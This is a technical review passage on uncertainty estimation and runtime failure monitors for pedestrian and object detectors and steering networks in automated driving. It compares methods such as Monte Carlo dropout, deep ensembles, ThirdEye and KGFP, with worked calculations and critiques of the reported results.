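The cluster score would be most useful to a safety engineer as a warning that a network is processing images unlike its training data, since it needs body-part labels but no record of which pedestrians the detector missed. When Feifel altered the synthetic images, changes in brightness and saturation did not affect the 99th-percentile score, while a change in contrast lowered it by 0.02 and a change in hue by 0.11. Moving from synthetic to real streets lowered it by 0.09, less than the change in hue. With the same move, the foreground miss measure rose from 2.44% or 3.38%, depending on the feature extractor,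 to 9.98%. The two datasets differ in difficulty, so the rise is not all due to the shift, but a cluster score of 0.82 alone would have given an engineer little reason to expect it.

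## What do metrics on uncertainty maps measure?

Uncertainty estimates are a more direct attempt to warn of errors than Feifel's cluster score, because they are designed to be high wherever the network is likely to be wrong. Engineers use several kinds of metric to check whether they are, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### How engineers make an uncertainty map

The uncertainty map that takes the least compute shows the softmax entropy at each pixel, which needs only one pass through the network. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, explain that these entropy values are often too low because the training labels put all the probability on one class, which pushes the network towards extreme outputs.

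Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly on the same input, each time with randomly chosen units switched off, and compares the outputs. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. Ten to twenty passes gave good results, and 100 gave slightly better ones. In a larger network the passes hardly differed, perhaps because it had many redundant paths to the same output. Agreement between passes can therefore come from the network's design, so it doesn't prove that the answer is right.

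A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting values. Henne and colleagues got good results with five networks and slightly better ones with seven. Storing and running five networks takes a lot of memory and computing power for a car, but engineers can compute the uncertainty from the networks' outputs alone, as with softmax entropy.

Single-pass methods train the network to output an uncertainty value along with its prediction. One of them is evidential deep learning, which Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) use in *Visualizing Uncertainty*. The last layer gives each of K classes an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With S = Σ (eₖ + 1), the class probabilities and the uncertainty are

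pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S.

Suppose the classes are "pedestrian" and "background". With no evidence for either, S is 2, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100 and both probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Jeong and colleagues call missing evidence vacuity and conflicting evidence dissonance.

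Learned confidence is another single-pass method. The network gets a second output *c* between 0 and 1, and during training the program mixes the predicted probabilities *p* with the correct answer *y*:

p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y.

It also adds a penalty of −λ · ln *c*, where the developers choose the weight λ. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and *c* is 0.5, the mixture gives that class 0.6. This lowers the ordinary loss from 1.61 to 0.51 but adds a penalty of 0.69λ. A low *c* therefore reduces the total loss mainly on images that the network would otherwise get wrong.

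### Noisy data or limited knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A pedestrian 100 metres away in fog may be a few grey pixels, and more training data would not restore the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's limited knowledge. A person in an unusual costume may be sharp in the image but unlike anyone in the training images, and training on similar examples would reduce the uncertainty.

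Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the standard way to separate the two. Let pₙ be the class probabilities from pass *n* of N, and p̄ their average. Then

predictive entropy = H(p̄),

expected entropy = (1/N) · Σ H(pₙ),

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ H(pₙ).

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. Expected entropy estimates the part due to noise, and mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree, estimates the part due to limited knowledge. Here are two pixels with four passes each and only two possible classes:

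| | Probability of "person" in each pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes disagree | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 bit | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Passes agree | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

For the first pixel, the entropies of the four passes are 0.47, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.60. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.40 bits. In theory, a developer would collect more training images for the first pixel and look for a better camera for the second.

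Estimates of noise and estimates of limited knowledge are hard to tell apart in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found them strongly correlated on ImageNet photographs. *Position* (2025) reports that estimates of noise detect unfamiliar images about as well as estimates of limited knowledge, which should be better at this. The two are also about equally good at predicting where human annotators disagree.

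Part of the problem is arithmetic. If four of five passes give "person" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives 0.9, the predictive entropy is 0.14 bits. The formulas assign 0.09 bits to noise and only 0.05 to limited knowledge, even though four passes show no uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, this is the smallest possible noise part for any five predictions with the same predictive entropy. This limit affects confident predictions most, and larger networks make more of them.

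In their experiments on small images, mutual information fell to about 20% of the total in the largest networks. The noise estimate often detected unfamiliar classes better than mutual information did. Larger ensembles reduce the problem but take more computing time. The distinction matters little for a warning in the car, because both kinds of uncertainty are reasons for caution, but it matters more to a developer deciding whether collecting more data would help.

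### Calibration error

Labels for the correct uncertainty of a pixel rarely exist, as Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) note in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*. Most measures therefore compare uncertainty with errors over a whole dataset. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, the engineer sorts predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

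ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*, *n* the total, accₘ the share that are right, and confₘ the average confidence.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average confidence of 0.95, and 540 of them (90%) are right. The other 400 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 260 of them (65%) are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.05. The first group is overconfident, which could be dangerous, and the second is underconfident, which is mostly a nuisance, but the formula uses only the size of the difference.

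A network can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty doesn't help identify its errors. For example, a detector that assigns every box a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect boxes.

Temperature scaling also improves calibration without making wrong boxes easier to separate from right ones, because it keeps the pedestrian probabilities in the same order. It is applied after training and divides the network's raw scores by a number T before softmax. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.87 becomes 0.72. Temperature scaling does not guarantee any error rate, whereas conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers aim to do so.

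Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. In a street scene, pedestrians take up far fewer pixels than the road, so a segmentation network can have a low average calibration error while being badly overconfident about pedestrians.

For detectors, the calibration error also depends on the overlap threshold chosen to decide whether a box counts as correct. It leaves out missed pedestrians, because they have no box and therefore no confidence score. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for detection transformers, uses Probabilistic Detection Quality as its main uncertainty measure. This score combines the quality of class probabilities and box positions, and every missed object or false box counts as zero.

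Box positions need calibrated uncertainty too. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns three-dimensional detection, includes a simple baseline in which the variance of each box value depends only on the distance *d* to the object:

σ²(d) = a · d + b.

If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.05, with distances in metres, the position of an object 20 metres away has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A more complex estimate from inside the network is useful only if it performs better than this formula.

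### From uncertain pixels to false segments

Uncertainty is useful as a warning only if it is higher for errors than for correct predictions. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

In segmentation, single pixels are a poor basis for warnings because uncertainty tends to be high along the borders of objects, even when the network has recognized them correctly. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2020) instead judge whole segments, which are connected patches of pixels with the same predicted class. They count a segment as false if it does not overlap any labelled area of that class.

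Their program averages the entropy and the gap between the highest class probabilities over each segment. It also divides the segment's area by the length of its boundary. A simple statistical model then learns from labelled images to predict whether a segment is false, which they call meta-classification. A second model predicts the segment's intersection over union with the labels. They tested both models on two segmentation networks, using Cityscapes:

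| Network | Measure | Average entropy alone | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65 | AUROC for false segments | 77.9% | 87.7% |
| Xception65 | Share of variation in IoU explained | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| MobilenetV2 | AUROC for false segments | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| MobilenetV2 | Share of variation in IoU explained | 49.1% | 81.5% |

Not all of this gain comes from better use of uncertainty, because the additional measures include the segment's shape, and a tiny or ragged segment may well be suspicious whatever its entropy. The warnings are far from reliable. For Xception65, the model classified 81.9% of segments correctly, compared with 74.9% for a naive baseline. Rottmann and colleagues split the segments into training and test sets. If segments from the same image ended up in both, the results are somewhat too favourable.

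They then extended the method to video from the KITTI driving dataset by tracking each segment over up to ten earlier frames. The AUROC rose to 88.7%, about five percentage points above the single-frame version with a linear model, but some of the gain came from switching to more powerful models. A small neural network predicted the intersection over union best from a single frame in three of five training set-ups.

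Another model, trained with only the stronger Xception65 network's predictions as labels, explained 86.9% of the variation in intersection over union, compared with 87.0% when trained with human labels. Developers could therefore train such models on far more video than people could label.

Meta-classification can judge only the segments that a network predicts, and a completely missed pedestrian leaves no "person" segment to judge. To reduce such misses, Rottmann and colleagues divide each class probability by how often that class occurs at that position in the training images, and pick the class with the highest ratio. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.04 for "person" and 0.96 for "road", and these classes occur there in 1% and 60% of the training images. The ratios are 4 and 1.6, so the program picks "person" instead of "road".

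On Cityscapes, this rule markedly reduced the number of people the networks missed completely, but made the predicted "person" segments less precise. Rottmann and colleagues suggest using the rule's output as a second map that marks where the network may have overlooked someone.

### Errors that raise no warning

Henne and colleagues measure what remains after a system has discarded its uncertain predictions. A threshold divides predictions into certain and uncertain. The remaining error rate (RER) and remaining accuracy rate (RAR) are

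RER = (certain but wrong) / (all predictions),

RAR = (certain and right) / (all predictions).

Suppose a network classifies 960 of 1,000 traffic signs correctly, and 900 of those predictions are certain. Of its 40 errors, 30 are uncertain and 10 are certain. The remaining error rate is 1% and the remaining accuracy rate is 90%. The other 9% of signs trigger a fallback, such as slowing down. An engineer needs both rates because a network whose predictions were all uncertain would have a remaining error rate of zero but would keep the car always in fallback mode.

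They compared softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential learning on three image datasets. Deep ensembles gave the best overall trade-off on all three:

- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ensembles reduced the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of remaining accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout could reduce it further, but at a cost of almost four percentage points of accuracy.
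- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rate could fall from almost 12% to 2% if the engineer accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. Learned confidence came second.
- On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and softmax were close together. Softmax did surprisingly well, but the other methods could reduce the error further. Evidential learning did not train well enough for Henne and colleagues to include it.

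The CIFAR-10 result would be hard to use in a car because, at that setting, 23% of images trigger the fallback, and the network would have classified more than half of them correctly. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, so the improvement there amounts to a little over 20 errors.

Learned confidence worked better with a larger network, but softmax got worse with the same network, both in calibration and in reducing the remaining error rate. The good softmax result on traffic signs may therefore not hold for the large networks that car makers use for perception.

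An engineer who chose a method by calibration error alone might have rejected learned confidence, even though it came second on the trade-off that matters for a fallback. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles were the best calibrated, while learned confidence was often low even for correct answers.

All these tests use images of one object each. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, which an image classifier cannot do. Such a miss is an error without a warning and should count towards the remaining error rate. The rate also weights all errors equally, so an engineer would need to compute it separately for dangerous ones.

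### What uncertainty contributes to safety engineering

Researchers often justify work on uncertainty by saying that safety-critical systems need it. Aravantinos and Schlicht examine what it contributes and conclude that it can serve as a diagnostic mechanism, like those that detect random hardware faults while a system is running. Engineers list the possible faults, find a way to detect each one, and then decide how the system should react.

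The faults have to be specific, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or getting a vehicle's orientation wrong by more than a set angle. Each fault is either present or absent, so a safety engineer has no direct use for an uncertainty of 0.37. The engineer needs a threshold and a count of how many faults it catches, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. In the traffic-sign example, the threshold catches 30 of 40 errors, a coverage of 75%. The remaining error rate follows directly:

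RER = error rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage) = 4% × 25% = 1%.

A network with a 2% error rate and 50% coverage would have the same remaining error rate. A lower remaining error rate can therefore come from a more accurate network, even if its uncertainty estimate is worse at catching errors. Deep ensembles usually improve accuracy too, so their lead in the comparison by Henne and colleagues is not all due to better uncertainty estimates.

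Measuring coverage avoids the question of what an uncertainty value means, and Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it the most promising approach. The analogy with hardware is less convincing, because random hardware faults can occur in identical parts at different times, whereas a network without random passes always gives the same output for the same image. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that nobody can predict how a slightly different image will change the output, so network errors look random in practice.

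That is a fair reason to count them, but the coverage still depends on which images are in the test set. An image that causes an error may also keep the uncertainty low, because the same network usually produces both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate, whereas two separate temperature sensors are less likely to fail together.

### Unfamiliar streets and unknown objects

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested how detectors trained on ordinary photographs responded to six kinds of distribution shift. On one of the hardest test sets, which shows objects as tattoos, the detection score of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, fell by about 76%, and its average entropy nearly doubled from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETR, a detection transformer, lost 69% of its score, but its entropy rose only slightly, as did YOLOv8's.

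The paper attributes this to overconfidence in the two newer detectors. That is plausible, but the size of the rise does not prove it, because entropy can have a different scale in detectors that compute class scores differently. Even a small rise would be useful if a threshold could separate errors from correct detections, so comparing the remaining error rates would be more informative.

Recalibration with familiar images offers limited protection because, as *Ev-YOLO* (2026) notes, it transfers poorly to shifted data. *Ev-YOLO* applies evidential learning to the position of each box edge. On every dataset, its uncertainty separated errors from correct predictions better than the baseline's did, and the separation improved under distribution shift. This is encouraging for box positions, but it doesn't help when the detector predicts no box for a person.

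Unknown objects are harder still, because most of these networks can divide probability only among the classes they were trained on. Jeong and colleagues give the example of an image showing the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist. Their network had ten classes, including "parachute" and "church" but not "statue". It assigned a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", leaving a vacuity of only 0.21. The parachutist accounts for the "parachute" value, but the heat map for "church" lay mainly on the statue.

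In another of their examples, an ordinary cat had a vacuity of 0.28, although "cat" was one of the network's classes. The two values are not strictly comparable because they come from different networks, but they show that a measure of missing evidence can be low for an unknown object. Both the cat and the statue had high dissonance. If an unknown object on the road looked enough like a single known class, both vacuity and dissonance could be low.

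The remaining error rate can reveal this weakness only if the test set contains unknown objects. A low rate on familiar classes alone doesn't show whether the network would confidently label a fallen mattress as road.

### How the methods compare now

Newer benchmarks use street scenes and larger networks, but no method has emerged as clearly the best. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared several methods on MUAD, a driving dataset with 551 familiar test images and 1,668 that contain a distribution shift. Deep ensembles were the most accurate and the best at deciding which predictions to discard and detecting unfamiliar data. However, they were less well calibrated than a single network, unlike in the CIFAR-10 test by Henne and colleagues. A compact variant called Packed-Ensembles gave promising results with a quarter of the parameters.

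*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) is a much broader study of segmentation on Cityscapes and simulated street scenes. It tested 39 configurations that used Monte Carlo dropout, altered copies of the image, earlier video frames, or combinations of these. Compared with a single ordinary pass, a method could be around 75% better or clearly worse, depending on the dataset, network and task.

Combining different sources of variation helped most with calibration but otherwise did not beat simpler methods, and earlier video frames often helped too little to justify using them. For some tasks, a single pass was good enough. The study did not test deep ensembles of separately trained networks, so it does not contradict their strong results in other studies.

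*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) tests four methods on a segmentation network built on SAM2, a large pretrained vision model. It also finds trade-offs between accuracy, reliability and computing time, both on Cityscapes and on data from outside the training domain. A car maker therefore has to decide whether it wants calibrated confidence or reliable warnings, and then repeat the comparison with its own network and data.

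### Which part of the image causes the uncertainty?

An uncertainty map shows where a prediction is uncertain, but the cause may be elsewhere in the input. For example, if a van hides a person's legs, the uncertain pixels could be on the person's upper body. Uncertainty attribution produces a heat map that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the uncertainty, rather than to the prediction.

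*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) studies a method that makes an ordinary heat map for each random pass and then calculates the variance at every pixel. A pixel with heat values of 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 0 has a variance of 0.065. A pixel with 0.3 in every pass has the same average influence but a variance of zero, so it contributes nothing to the uncertainty.

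These variances ignore how pixels vary together. Suppose only two pixels matter, and each pass gives a heat value of 0.6 to one and 0 to the other, alternating between them. The heat values add up to 0.6 in every pass. If this sum equals the network's score, as the method requires, the score never changes and there is no uncertainty to explain, yet both pixels get a variance of 0.09.

The method also works only with heat maps that are linear in the prediction and whose values add up to it, such as those from Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues proved their impossibility theorems under very similar conditions. The theorems concern predictions, not their uncertainty, but they are a reason to test these attributions before relying on them.

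Schiller and colleagues used eight metrics to compare methods that attribute uncertainty to input features, testing them on handwritten digits and a table of wine measurements. One metric measures whether uncertainty falls after removing the features with the highest attributions. Another measures whether a feature's attribution ranks higher after the feature is made abnormal.

Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of random patches in the digit images, and the patches moved down the ranking on average with every method. Either the attributions were poor or the test was unsuitable, and the experiment does not establish which. The same attributions were almost perfectly repeatable between runs, so repeatability is not evidence that an attribution is correct.

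The removal test was also unreliable. On the wine data, samples ranked similarly by score across attribution methods, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but on the digits the correlation was only 0.04. Removing part of an image can also create new uncertainty, a problem that also affects deletion scores for ordinary heat maps.

Jeong and colleagues make separate maps of missing and conflicting evidence. They draw a heat map Aₖ for each class, scale it to values between 0 and 1, and weight it by the network's belief bₖ in that class. The vacuity at position (i, j) is

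u(i, j) = 1 − Σₖ bₖ · Aₖ(i, j).

This formula gives the maximum vacuity of 1 to any region that influences no class. A patch of empty sky could therefore be marked as "missing evidence" even if it had nothing to do with the network's uncertainty about a pedestrian.

Tests of the maps removed pixels in order of vacuity, from highest to lowest and from lowest to highest. If a map is good, the order should make a large difference. The two results differed by 0.42 on handwritten digits but only 0.10 on small colour photographs. The tests used the correctly classified images with the highest belief. A safety engineer would want the same test on images where the network was uncertain or wrong.

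## How well do internal signals predict perception errors while driving?

A runtime monitor gives a warning during driving when a network's output should not be trusted. Testing such a monitor is the most direct way to find out whether an internal signal is linked to failure, because engineers can count how often warnings and failures coincide. In studies of networks that steer a car, a failure is a wrong steering angle or the car leaving the road, while in studies of detectors it is a missed object.

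### Heat maps from steering networks

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a small early test. They trained PilotNet, a network that predicts the steering-wheel angle from a camera image, on 54,000 images. They made a heat map for each image and trained a second network of the same design to predict from the map how far off PilotNet's angle would be. They counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of predictor on the camera images.

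For steering-wheel angles of up to 30 degrees, the predictor caught 42% of failures from heat maps and 18% from camera images. Between 30 and 60 degrees, the figures were 56% and 51%, and between 60 and 90 degrees, both were 68%. The heat maps helped mainly on gentle curves and straight roads. But Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so the heat-map version may have caught more failures because it warned more often. They also had to make the maps with a weakly trained PilotNet, because a highly accurate network would have made too few errors for the predictor to learn from.

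Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built *ThirdEye*, which needs no examples of failure because it learns what heat maps look like in normal driving and warns when they become unusual. They tested it on DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, in a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity. ThirdEye reduces each heat map to one number, either the average heat, the average change since the previous image, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder rebuilds images poorly when they are unlike those it was trained on.

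ThirdEye takes the highest score in each one-second window and compares it with a threshold. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of windows would trigger a warning in normal sunny driving, or one warning every 20 seconds on average.

The simulated car left the track 349 times, and each time counted as a failure. In about two thirds of these failures, a "mutant", a network with a deliberate fault such as wrongly labelled training data, was driving in sunshine. In the rest, a network without a deliberate fault was driving in darkness, rain, fog or snow that had not been in its training data. The rival monitor, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera image and uses nothing from inside the steering network.

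The main score combines precision P, the share of warnings that were right, and recall R, the share of failures that had a warning:

F₃ = 10 · P · R / (9 · P + R).

The F₃ score gives recall much more weight than precision. The version of ThirdEye that tracks changes between heat maps had an average precision of 44%, a recall of 99% and an F₃ of 85%, compared with 31%, 86% and 57% for SelfOracle.

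Part of ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle seems to come from an error in the paper. For the most extreme weather and lighting, the paper reports a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F₃ of 33% for SelfOracle, but that precision and recall give an F₃ of about 68%. If they are right, SelfOracle's average F₃ rises to about 69%, and ThirdEye's relative lead shrinks from 49% to about 23%.

### Ensembles against heat maps

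Two of ThirdEye's developers later tested it against uncertainty estimates. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same simulator and steering network, with 265 failures. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering angle, either between the members of a deep ensemble or between repeated passes with Monte Carlo dropout. These are the results, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before a failure:

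| Monitor | F₃, extreme weather and light | F₃, milder weather | F₃, faulty networks | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 87% | 89% | 93% | 78% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 71% | 67% | 90% | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 84% | 24% | 88% |

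Deep ensembles did well on all three kinds of failure, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye each did well on one. SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, where it beat the ensemble of five networks. This makes sense because SelfOracle detects unusual images. A snowstorm changes the camera image, but a faulty network driving in sunshine receives ordinary images until the car leaves the road.

The small ensemble was also fast, at 2.5 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles because it has to make a heat map for every image.

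In the 2022 study, ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in extreme weather, even with SelfOracle's score corrected to 68%. In the 2024 study, SelfOracle beat ThirdEye. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed scores to window length. The earlier study treated 15 images as one second, but different computers recorded the simulations at different frame rates, so the new study used the actual rate for each. It also used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. If such choices can reverse a ranking, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one monitor is better than another.

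The thresholds differ between monitors too. Grewal and colleagues tried five levels and report each monitor's results at the level where it scored best on these failures. For the ensembles, this was a threshold that 0.1% of windows in normal driving should exceed, or one false alarm about every 17 minutes, compared with every 20 seconds for ThirdEye. These are expected rates from a fitted statistical distribution. The precision figures are harder to interpret because both papers say in one place that they counted false alarms in normal driving and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions.

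The averages also don't show how far ahead failures were detected. Earlier work with this simulator found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five networks caught 84% of failures overall and 70% of those in milder weather. One second ahead, it caught all of them.

The ensembles' uncertainty estimates also call for caution because they apparently came from different networks than the ones that had left the road. Grewal and colleagues took recorded drives from the earlier study and trained new networks for the estimates, keeping only those that could drive several sunny laps without a mistake. This matters for the mutants. A mutant that drifts towards the verge produces camera images on which these sound networks may well disagree. Their disagreement is useful for a monitor, but it is closer to an independent check than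 to a signal from inside the failing network.

### Unfamiliar activations are a poor guide to misses

A missed pedestrian is harder to notice than a car leaving the track. The detector's output is the same as it would be for an empty road, so a monitor needs some other sign that something is wrong.

One early method looks for unfamiliar activation patterns. The runtime monitor in *nn-dependability-kit*, the toolbox that also measures neuron coverage, records which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off for each training image. During driving, it warns if an image produces a pattern that is not in the record. For example, if every training image switched on either the first two of four neurons or the last two, an image that switched on the first and the last would trigger a warning. These warnings predict errors only if errors tend to occur with unfamiliar patterns, but a detector can miss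 a person in an image with a familiar pattern or work perfectly on an image with a new one.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested the underlying assumption with finer measures than on-off patterns. The study used the detector YOLOv8 and 2,693 photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An image counted as unsafe if the detector missed at least one labelled person. Three standard methods compared the detector's activations with those from training images in which it had missed nobody, one of them by measuring the distance to the fifth most similar image.

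On ordinary photographs, the three methods that measure how unfamiliar the activations are barely predicted misses. Their AUROC for telling unsafe images from safe ones was 52.5% to 54.3%, close to chance. On unfamiliar kinds of images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, two of the three methods did better, at 66.2% and 68.9%.

### Learning from examples of misses

The researchers' own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), learns from images labelled as safe or unsafe. It combines the detector's feature maps with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on photographs without labels. It turns each of the two into a list of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes their cosine similarity:

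s = a · b / (|a| · |b|).

The value *s* is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises *s* for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones, and a low value triggers a warning. The AUROC was 92.9%, far above that of the three methods that only detect unfamiliar activations.

The best-known result is a "person recall" of about 85% at a false positive rate of 5%. This is the share of people the detector found in images the monitor did not flag, not the share of misses the monitor caught. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of safe validation images would trigger a warning, then discarded every test image that triggered one. The detector had found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, compared with 64.3% across all images.

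Suppose the images contain 1,000 people, of whom the detector finds 643 and misses 357. If the monitor accepts images with 600 of these people, the detector has found 507 of them and missed 93, so the monitor has caught 264 of the 357 misses, or 74%. If it accepts images with only 300 people, it has caught about 87% of the misses but has also rejected most of the material. The paper doesn't give the share of images rejected, so its result can't be converted into a share of misses caught.

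Comparisons with simpler versions are good evidence that a detector's feature maps contain information about its own misses, though the designs also differed in other ways. A classifier that used only DINO's description reached a person recall of 69.1%. One that also used the detector's feature maps reached 83.7%, and comparing directions added less than a percentage point. The paper reports no version trained on the feature maps alone, so it is unclear how much DINO contributes.

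The advantage largely disappeared on unfamiliar images. Person recall averaged 34.2% over six unfamiliar kinds of image, compared with 29.1% without any monitor and 32.8% for one of the simple activation methods. In bad weather, the kind most relevant to driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The 85% given in the paper's conclusion for both familiar and unfamiliar images is inconsistent with its results.

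### Does the monitor beat the detector's own confidence?

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) used driving data to compare their monitor with the detector's confidence scores, which need no extra computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not make this comparison for KGFP. Keser and Knoll's monitor, Layer Feature Attention, averages the feature maps of four layers over the whole image. A small transformer then learns how much weight to give each layer when predicting whether the detector has missed any labelled vehicle or person.

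The tests used two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on two sets of street images, KITTI and BDD100K. One baseline used only the detector's softmax scores, and another (LFR) used only its last layer.

| Detector and data | AUROC, softmax scores | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Failures without a warning, last layer | Failures without a warning, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 6% | 21% |
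| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% | 20% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 33% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 4% | 3% |

On KITTI, internal signals clearly improved on the softmax scores. On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, LFA's lead was at most 1.5 percentage points, and the last layer alone did slightly worse than the softmax scores. The most useful layers also differed between the datasets. With Faster R-CNN, the transformer gave most weight to the second layer on KITTI and the third on BDD100K. A car maker therefore can't assume that a monitor tuned on one set of roads will suit another.

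The last two columns depend on each monitor's threshold. Keser and Knoll give no false-alarm rates, but their other scores imply that about 31% of LFA's warnings were false in the test where it missed only 3% of failures. Some apparent false alarms may be due to labelling errors, as in one image where the detector correctly found distant vehicles that nobody had labelled.

### A monitor that watches the weather

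Information about driving conditions is another alternative to internal signals. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor from human-readable rules. It uses only the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. The program groups similar conditions and learns whether the detector tends to miss objects in each group. For YOLOv5 on BDD100K, it found ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of which consisted of very dark images of city streets on clear nights.

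Such rules help an engineer decide where a system should not operate, but they gave poor warning of errors. In tests under conditions the rules allowed, the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of images. The rule-based monitor caught 4% of these images and raised false alarms on 2.5% of the others. A decision tree with the same inputs caught 47%, with false alarms on 35% of the others, which is not much better than chance. The rule-based monitor caught none of the about 11 hazardous misses, in which the detector missed a vehicle in the region ahead of the car.

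Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain was small because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions, but 41% of images still had misses, so there were many left to catch. Their figures are also inconsistent. The images with caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. It is still fairly clear that the conditions alone predict misses poorly, so internal signals could improve the predictions.

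### Why most warnings can be false

How useful a monitor is also depends on how common failures are. Suppose 5% of images contain a miss, and a monitor catches 85% of them, with false alarms on 5% of the other images. For 10,000 images this gives:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed something | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Detector missed nothing | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

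The monitor flags 900 of the 10,000 images (9%), and 425 of those warnings (47%) are correct. In 75 images the detector misses something and the monitor gives no warning, so the remaining error rate is 0.75%.

The same monitor's warnings would be correct more often on a benchmark with more errors. If 41% of images contained a miss, as in the test by Salvi and colleagues, 92% of the warnings would be correct, compared with 1.7% if one image in a thousand contained a miss.

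Keser and Knoll's results with DETR on KITTI appear to come from a test in which errors were common. The published scores for the last-layer monitor imply that 96% of its warnings were correct. With an AUROC of 89.1%, that requires at least about 59% of the images to contain a miss. A car maker should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use them to calculate what share of warnings would be correct on its own roads.

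A false-alarm rate of 5% per image is also very high for a moving car. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 10,000 in about 17 minutes, and in the example 475 of them would trigger false alarms. These would probably come in clusters because successive images look alike, so the car would brake fewer than 475 times. An engineer could require several warnings in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction to a real miss.

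### What simulated and benchmark failures leave out

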